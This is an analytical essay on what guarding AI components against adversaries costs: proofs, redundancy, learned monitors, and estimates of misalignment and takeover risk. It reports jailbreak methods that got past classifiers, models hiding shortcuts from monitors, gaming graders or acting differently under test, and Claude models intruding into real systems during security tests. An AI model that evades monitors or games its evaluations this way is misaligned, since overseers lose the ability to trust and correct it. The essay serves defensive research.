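The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, rates attacks by a score called attack potential. Evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, equipment and non-public product information an attack requires, and for how difficult it is to get access. A total below 10 is basic, 10 to 13 is enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 is moderate, 20 to 24 is high, and 25 or more is beyond high. A product resists a grade of attacker if the evaluators find no workable attack within that attacker's means.

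A hypothetical attack that requires an expert (6 points), up to two months (7) and restricted documents (3) scores 16, which is moderate. If an AI tool lets a proficient person (3) carry it out within a day (0) using the same documents (3), the score falls to 6, which is in the lowest grade. The product hasn't changed, but much weaker attackers can now defeat it. A grade, like a failure rate, can therefore go out of date when the environment changes.

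On this scale, difficult access can add 10 points to an attack's score, and many products depend on those points. A wrapped component is harder to defend against because it already has access.

### Measuring effort instead of time

These scales rank attackers, but they can't predict how often a system will suffer a breach. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, made this objection to the security ratings of their time and proposed a measure modelled on reliability. Reliability engineers estimate how long a system will run before it fails. Time works badly for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replace it with the effort that the attacker spends. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

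R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e.

Effort combines money, time, skill and experience. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* also lists computing time and working hours. Effort can measure attacks for which the system's running time is irrelevant. For example, whether a bribe succeeds depends on its size, and someone who hides a flaw in the design does nearly all the work before the system exists.

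Owners still want to know the risk per year, so they also need to estimate how fast attackers spend effort. Suppose a breach takes 1,000 hours of expert work. An attacker who spends ten hours a week needs almost two years. If AI agents can do the same work in one night, the yearly risk rises even though R(e) hasn't changed.

An attacker's effort also behaves differently from operating time because attackers learn. In the simplest reliability model, a system that has run for a year without failing is no more likely to fail tomorrow than it was on its first day. Littlewood and colleagues contrast this with an attacker who tries n possible passwords without repeating any. After m failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n − m). With 1,000 passwords, the chance rises from 0.1% at the start to 1% after 900 failures. The list of failed passwords is valuable even before a breach,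 because the attacker could sell it. A long record of repelled attacks may therefore mean that a wrapper is strong, or that an attacker has nearly finished searching it for a weakness.

Littlewood and colleagues call their proposal tentative. Attackers invent attacks that the owner never imagined, so nobody can list the possible inputs in advance, which reliability engineers can do, at least in principle. The method also needs data on actual breaches, so they suggest starting with systems that need only modest security, whereas a wrapper meant to prevent a rare disaster needs very high security.

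### Four parts of the tax

It helps to divide the safety tax into four parts, because an adversary affects them differently.

| Part of the tax | With random faults and ordinary bugs | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Building and proving the wrapper | Engineers show that faults don't spread and that the fallback works | They also have to rule out leaks, tampering and forged readings |
| Running it | Safety margins, checks and spare copies | More copies, cleared caches and heavier monitors |
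| Useful actions it refuses | Actions too close to the limit | Also harmless actions that resemble harmful ones |
| Finding and repairing gaps | The work shrinks as the system matures | The work continues as long as the adversary improves |

If a proof already covers every command, assuming an adversary adds almost nothing to the margin. The braking car needs the same extra 3 metres whether its controller is faulty or malicious. The additional safety tax comes from what the proof leaves out, and some of it has been measured.

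### Machines that crash and machines that lie

Spare copies are the clearest case. Suppose a wrapper keeps its records on n machines, up to f of which may fail. It can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f machines may never reply. Any two operations may therefore reach only n − f machines each, with at least n − 2f in common. Only these shared machines can pass information from the earlier operation to the later one.

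If faulty machines simply crash, one shared machine is enough, so n − 2f must be at least 1. If faulty machines can lie, up to f of the shared machines may be liars, and the honest ones can be sure of outnumbering them only if there are at least f + 1 more. But the operation doesn't need a majority if it can recognize a genuine record, for example by a signature. It then needs only one honest machine in the overlap, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1. The totals are

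n = 2f + 1 for crashes

n = 3f + 1 for lies

Engineers need three machines to tolerate one that might crash, and four to tolerate one that an adversary might control. To tolerate three bad machines, they need seven if the machines can only crash and ten if an adversary might control them.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved a limit on how many lying machines a system can tolerate. They presented the machines as officers who have to agree on an order. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. He has to obey the commander in case the second lieutenant is the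 traitor. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant obeys his order for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three versions of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant still has two true versions. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

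The 1982 proof assumes that a traitor can misreport what someone else said. Fewer machines are enough if messages are signed and always arrive on time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, the system needs at least 3f + 1 machines even with signatures.

Tolerating machines that lie, then, never takes more than 50% more machines than tolerating crashes. The larger expense is making it realistic to assume that at most f machines fail at once. Random crashes seldom hit many machines at once, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy of the software can use it on every identical copy. To prevent this, engineers would have to write several different versions, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even separately written versions share mistakes.

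### The price of a proof

The effort needed to verify a small wrapper is best documented for seL4, the microkernel from the earlier section on partitions. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says that the original proof covered 7,500 of them. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that developing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving that it does what its specification requires took 20.5, nine of which went into general tools and methods. The paper estimates that a team could build and verify a similar new kernel in 8 person-years.

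Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much work assuming an adversary adds. Proving integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission, took another 7.4 person-months, but integrity helps contain bugs as well as attacks. Confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn data without permission, matters mainly if someone wants the data. Proving it took 40.7 person-months (3.4 person-years), including changes to the kernel and the earlier proofs. That is about 16% on top of the work for correctness and integrity.

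The added effort was this small because the researchers could prove confidentiality for a simplified description of the kernel and carry the result over to the code. They estimate that the confidentiality proof would have taken at least 20 person-years without the earlier proof. The result holds only if devices other than the timer can't interrupt the processor, so software has to keep checking them for new data. It also doesn't cover timing channels. Defending against those took further research and increased running times by up to 5.5% in Ge and colleagues' tests.

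Verification can also make a kernel slower. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified version of seL4 and 188 in the fastest unverified one. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but each further optimization means more proof work for a smaller gain.

The extra proof work that comes with assuming an adversary is a strong reason to keep a wrapper small. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If assuming an adversary doubles the length of the statement engineers have to prove about a wrapper, the proof may become four times as long.

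### The price of a learned monitor

Many properties that people want from an AI model can't be stated precisely enough to prove, so developers use learned monitors instead. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the overhead of one kind, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that read a conversation and block dangerous content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The adversary is a user who searches for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for most dangerous questions in a field.

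*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked in an automated test from 14% to over 95%. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power, and the system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

People also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype of the classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so the strongest evidence of safety doesn't come from the system with the low safety tax. One apparent success came from a mistake in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after a classifier had flagged a problem.

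*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less computing power. A simple probe monitors the guarded model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check. The new system needs 3.5% as much extra computing power as the older design. If the older design's overhead was still 23.7%, the new overhead would be about 0.8%. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38%, but the improved design explains only part of that drop, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused just 0.073%.

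In this example, assuming an adversary adds little to the cost of running the monitor or to the number of refusals, but much more to the cost of testing. Red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, spent about 1,736 hours on the new version and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious attack, which took 30 hours. It got the model to answer most of the test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The older design had yielded 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts.

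These measures are based on effort, as Littlewood and colleagues wanted, but they are still imprecise. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging but doesn't settle whether the new system is harder to break. The calculation also assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unlikely if the attackers learn.

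A monitor can also reduce how capable the model is for an attacker. Some jailbreaks make the model take a dangerous question apart and disguise its answer, which leaves less of its ability for answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such methods to a science test, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They warn that this difference suggests attackers can find methods that lower the model's performance less.

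### A search without an end

Assuming an adversary changes the last part of the tax the most. Engineers dealing with ordinary bugs can stop testing once the remaining ones cause failures rarely enough. An adversary can search for those rare bugs, so engineers who assume one have to keep looking too.

The work continues after the first defence is built, as the classifiers illustrate. Testers got past the first generation by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces or replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, then built a two-stage version that needs less compute. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Each new design had to be attacked again because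 the results for the old one didn't carry over. The tests also have to be adapted to the defence, as shown by the 12 published defences that failed against adaptive attacks.

AI is making this search easier for everyone. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count gave 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches.

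More published flaws don't necessarily mean less security, because defenders can repair the flaws they know about. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The share of all flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but at a constant share, doubling the number of flaws would also double the number exploited.

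Google's figures show a similar trend, though Google seems to count exploitation much more narrowly. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws in Google's count between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a repair, which shows them where the flaw was. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. When a wrapper has a gap, its operator therefore has to repair the gap and then quickly update every copy.

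A small conventional wrapper could benefit if its owner searches for flaws before an adversary does, because a few thousand lines of code may contain few enough flaws to find them all. The search for a learned monitor's flaws has no such end point, because they are the inputs it misjudges, and there may be too many to list.

### Cheaper proofs

AI has also made proofs much cheaper to write. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including developing their method. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus rent for several virtual machines. Their own time was probably the largest cost. If both worked on nothing else, they spent about seven person-months, compared with 246 for seL4's correctness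 proof.

The comparison is loose because the two projects proved different things, and seL4's team had to invent many of the methods that later projects could use. The two xv6 researchers are also experts, and they typed over 6,000 instructions to the agents. But *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) also supports the trend, finding that general coding agents write proofs better than systems built for the task.

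Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem guarantees that the kernel will stay safe when a user runs any unverified program in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the program can change files only through those already open when it starts. A wrapper needs this guarantee. However, the proof doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, a guarantee that seL4's researchers needed 3.4 person-years to add to their own proof.

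Proofs have also become easier to maintain, which matters if an adversary keeps forcing repairs. The researchers updated their xv6 proof 26 times to match new versions of the code. The median update took 35 minutes of the agents' time, and the longest took about 12 hours. By contrast, Donaldson notes that adding one feature to seL4 required around a person-year of new proof work.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) distinguishes between producing proofs and trusting them. The effort needed to trust a proof has fallen less than the effort needed to produce one. The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it, because a small program checks every step. People do have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, to make sure the theorem means what they want. Those come to about 4,600 lines, plus some 21,000 lines that describe the processor.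 As Donaldson points out, a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their description of the machine against three implementations, they found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one test showed that the disk may handle requests out of order, which the description had assumed could not happen. They also found an error in the official description of the processor, which allowed one core to restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. An attacker would look for an error like that, even if ordinary programs might never run into it.

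Donaldson and his colleagues are now trying to bring such proofs closer to AI systems. Their Keystone project aims to verify the software that runs language models, including the isolation between customers whose requests share a GPU. They chose this software partly because its task can be specified precisely, since a model computes each next token by a known mathematical function. The specification covers whether the software runs the model correctly, but not whether the model's answers are safe.

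### When the saving survives

A wrapper saves engineers the work of examining the component. They can still skip that work when facing an adversary if the guarantee covers every possible component, as it does for the braking car. Easier proofs save more work overall because they make the wrapper easier to build without adding any work on the component.

The wrapper saves less work when engineers try to reduce the number of useful actions it refuses. Miller and colleagues describe existing switching rules as overly conservative and use reinforcement learning to find better ones. In most of their tests, the new rules let the untrusted controller act considerably more often. But the new rules rely on how that particular controller behaves. A different controller could do something harmful in a state where the old one was safe, so engineers would have to find and check a new rule.

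A graded threat model has the same effect. A wrapper that resists only moderately capable attackers is safe only around a component that is no more capable than they are. Engineers have to guess how capable human attackers will be, but they can test an AI model. Those tests are an examination of the component, though, and they no longer apply when a new version arrives. They also tend to underestimate the model, because it may have abilities that the tests fail to bring out. For example, a red-teamer needed 30 hours to defeat the newest classifiers, but that is little evidence of how long a future model would need.

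Which option is cheaper depends on how often the component changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrapper designed for every possible component blocks useful work worth $1 million a year. A less strict wrapper blocks work worth $100,000 a year, but its safety argument requires $200,000 of tests for each new version of the model. The less strict wrapper is cheaper with four new versions a year, when it costs $900,000, but not with five, when it costs $1.1 million.

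Engineers can make different choices for different parts of the system. When an AI model writes software, for example, they can control its access to files without examining the model. But to show that its software is harmless, they need either evidence about the model itself or a thorough check of every program it writes, which could take more work than the model saves.

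## Is an adversary the right model for an AI component?

Whether the extra safety overhead is justified depends partly on how likely an AI component is to behave like an attacker. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and some think engineers shouldn't need to know.

### Assume the worst

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for preparing for the worst. A security expert in the dialogue distinguishes random inputs, which would almost never trigger a very rare flaw, from inputs chosen by someone who understands the program. The expert adds that the optimization matters more than the adversary. The argument can therefore apply to a trained model even if the model does not want to get past its wrapper.

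The dialogue also criticizes the habit of answering each imagined attack with another defence. Suppose a computer keeps users' passwords in an encrypted file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. An attacker who can read the file can probably read the whole disk, so hiding one key, or even seven, adds little protection. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that cannot easily be turned back into the password. The system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

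Yudkowsky gives the same advice for AI. If developers worry that a system might improve itself dangerously fast overnight, they should make it suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked it, rather than rely on an estimate of its speed. The proof for the braking car similarly removes an assumption, because it holds for any controller. Adding a second learned monitor is more like adding another hidden key, because developers still have to assume that it works.

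Guaranteeing good behaviour in every situation may be impossible, so a narrower version of this view concentrates on models that stay competent in unfamiliar situations but pursue a goal that nobody intended. This failure is more dangerous than simply performing badly, but it may also be easier to detect. Training makes a model competent only at things it does during training, so whatever drives such a failure should leave some trace during training, which developers could look for in the model's internal activity.

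Testing is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a model's first flaw appears after 2 seconds of running, the second after 4, the third after 8, and so on. A year of testing reveals 24 flaws. If the developer then runs 10,000 copies for a year, another 14 appear.

Worst-case thinking has critics among security experts too. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, warns that it causes a kind of blindness. A designer can always imagine a stronger opponent, until the only safe wrapper is one that blocks everything, and imagining the worst doesn't show which protections are worth adding. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* recommends separating the reasons for thinking this way, one of which is that something is optimizing against you. If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss. Such optimization is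 a good reason to assume the worst about the commands a model chooses, but not about how fast a brake wears out.

### Training is not an attacker

Some alignment researchers think the comparison with computer security is misleading. Attackers adapt, so a filter that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. Training doesn't adapt to a developer's methods in this way. If a training method produces a well-behaved model 99 times out of 100, using it doesn't make it less likely to work next time. Users do search for jailbreaks, but models don't normally steer conversations towards them.

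These researchers also doubt that a model has to withstand every manipulation. Enough pain or exhaustion could probably make anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and a model could do the same. They add that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a security system. Engineers can often swap two neighbouring layers with little loss, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can make it useless. Intuitions from security may therefore be wrong for neural networks, and vice versa.

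They accept that a badly misaligned model would be an adversary. But while developers are working out how to avoid creating such a model, it doesn't exist yet, so it can't sabotage their work.

The main weakness of this argument is that training adapts to anything that affects the score. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, and o3 became more responsive to graders as training went on. Neither result required a hostile plan, but both effects would weaken a monitor used in training. The remaining failures also matter, because even if a method produces a badly behaved model only 1% of the time, safety engineers often have to meet limits many thousands of times stricter.

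### Don't build the opponent

*Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a system that searches for ways around its safeguards is a design failure even if it never finds one. If an AI has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to protect the switch. If the AI isn't ready to use the internet, they should first design it not to try, then disconnect it anyway.

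The entry compares such barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't plan to let it melt down just because the shell could contain it. If an AI did try to escape, its designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

By this standard, a wrapper should rarely have to act. For some of Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents, it acted hundreds of times per run. Those agents weren't trying to get around the wrapper, but with so many interventions, engineers would find it hard to notice one that should astonish them.

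Arbital itself calls the implementation of the principle a major open problem. An AI told to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so a capable planner has a reason to prevent that. Each obvious remedy leaves another problem:

- If the designers make it want an off-switch to exist, it still has a reason to keep people from pressing the switch.
- If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what people want.
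- If they make it want to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first create another program to fetch the coffee.

Designers could also try to build an AI that never thinks about the switch, but this is difficult because any accurate picture of its surroundings includes the switch.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that even if a model isn't faking good behaviour, its motivations have to carry over safely to new situations. This has to work the first time safety depends on it, before anyone has been able to test the model under the same conditions. The principle gives developers a good aim, but they therefore still need a wrapper until they can show they have achieved it.

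### Enforce the constraint, whatever the cause

In 2014 William Young and Nancy Leveson argued that safety and security engineers both try to prevent losses. The main difference is whether somebody intended the loss. They advise engineers to start with the constraints a system must obey and then ask how each could go unenforced, rather than with a list of possible attackers.

In their Stuxnet example, a centrifuge must never spin faster than a certain speed. An operator's mistake or malware could break this constraint, but a mechanical speed limiter might prevent the damage in either case. Similarly, engineers could spend less time debating whether an AI component is an adversary and more time on what its wrapper enforces.

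However, a wrapper that enforces a constraint against random faults may not enforce it against an adversary. PROFIsafe's checksum, for example, catches noise but not forgery. Engineers can ignore intent only after showing that enforcement doesn't depend on it. The method also requires precise constraints, which engineers still lack for much of what an AI model does.

### A mixture of two risks

Suppose a component acts adversarially with probability q, meaning that it selects actions because they get past the wrapper. Let g be the chance that it then finds a gap and causes harm, and r the chance that a component that isn't adversarial causes harm through a random failure. Then

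risk = q·g + (1 − q)·r

For one model used for a year, take q = 0.001, g = 0.5 and r = 0.000001. These figures are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

risk = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000501

| Change | Risk per million |
|---|---|
| None | 501 |
| r a thousand times smaller | 500 |
| g ten times smaller | 51 |
| q ten times smaller | 51 |
| Both g and q ten times smaller | 6 |

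In this example, the chance that the component is an adversary is only 1 in 1,000, but it accounts for 99.8% of the risk. Making random failures a thousand times rarer could take years of testing and would reduce the total risk by only 0.2%. The two kinds of risk would be equal only if q were about 1 in 500,000. If the real figures are even roughly like these, engineers should spend their effort on evidence about q and g.

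The formula can also be written as

risk = r + q·(g − r)

In this version, q matters only if an adversary is more likely to cause harm than a random failure is. If the wrapper is proven equally reliable with every component, then g equals r and q drops out. Young and Leveson's advice works best in that case. The non-adversarial principle is meant to reduce q, and critics of the security comparison think q is already low. Yudkowsky's advice amounts to choosing designs that stay safe even if an estimate of q is wrong.

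A single risk figure also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with the 0.05% risk calculated above. If the copies failed independently, there would be a 39% chance of at least one failure during the year, and the company could learn from it. But copies of one model share their training, so probably either all of them are adversarial or none are. In that case, there is a 99.9% chance of almost no failures and a 0.1% chance that about 500 copies cause harm. The expected number of failures is the same, but the company can learn little about the risk from a year without failures.

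### Why q and g can change

The same wrapper gives less protection as the component becomes more capable. If g is 0.01 for the current model and 0.5 for its successor, the risk in the example rises more than 45-fold, even though q and r haven't changed. Nobody could predict this increase from a long record without random failures.

Capability can also affect q. A model must be able to plan before it can plan against its monitor, whatever its training rewarded. Once a model can plan, q depends heavily on what its training rewards, so q may rise or fall from one version to the next.

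If training raises q and g together, multiplying their averages underestimates the risk. Suppose developers consider two outcomes of a training run equally likely. In one, q is 0.0001 and g is 0.1, and in the other, q is 0.0019 and g is 0.9. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.5, and their product is 0.0005. But the average of the two products is 0.00086, 72% higher, because the model that is more likely to be adversarial is also better at finding gaps.

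### Evidence about the chance of an adversary

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the finished models. It says each reason makes such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

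Four moderate reasons make a strong one only if they don't share a weakness, as with redundant monitors. One possible shared weakness is that models may behave better when they recognize a test, which would affect both the record of earlier models and the assessment of new ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a November lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (reported in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

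Counting incidents doesn't give a reliable estimate of q either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which makes the rate four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

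The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because the models had little opportunity to do the same thing in most of the transcripts in the larger search. Neither rate is an estimate of q, because the models may have believed that they were attacking simulated targets, as instructed, and the count would have missed a model that was waiting for a better opportunity.

Even a perfect test would have to be run on many separately trained models, because a million conversations with one model provide evidence about only one training result. To show with 95% confidence that a training method produces an adversarial model less than once in 1,000 times, developers would have to train about 3,000 models separately and find none adversarial. No developer can afford that for its largest models, so estimates of q depend on understanding how training shapes behaviour.

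Some research on that question is encouraging. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. The training carried over to the models' own behaviour even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

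By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that q had fallen, when the model had mostly learned to handle one kind of case. In December Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' result shows that broad generalization is possible, but developers can't yet count on it.

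Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

### Evidence about the chance of finding a gap

Evidence about g is somewhat better because capabilities are easier to test than intentions. In October the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training.

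In the formula's terms, the risk was low mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and the next model may be capable enough. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company withheld from the public version.

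The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Limited capability may not last long as a safeguard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In an assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If a wrapper is safe only because the component is weak, engineers would have to reassess it about twice as often as before.

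Wrappers can also have gaps that their owners don't notice. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse. It also reports that the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### Christiano's warning

Christiano's estimate of the risk is much higher. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said in the November lectures that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers a takeover "something like a coin flip". He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

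Paul Christiano thinks AI capability could grow very quickly. In an interview summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. He also thought that no single current approach to alignment had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

If a takeover requires such an AI, and both one-year figures assume the same pace of development, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once that AI exists. That is 600 times the 0.05% in the invented example. The comparison is rough, because a takeover is far worse than the failure of one wrapper and would probably involve many systems. Christiano's figures are also judgments rather than experimental results. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but that doesn't contradict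 him, because its conclusion rested mainly on limits that he expects AI to outgrow.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. For a wrapper, the most useful evidence would include how often its monitor missed deliberate attempts to get past it in tests, what the component could do in those tests, and what information it had about the wrapper.
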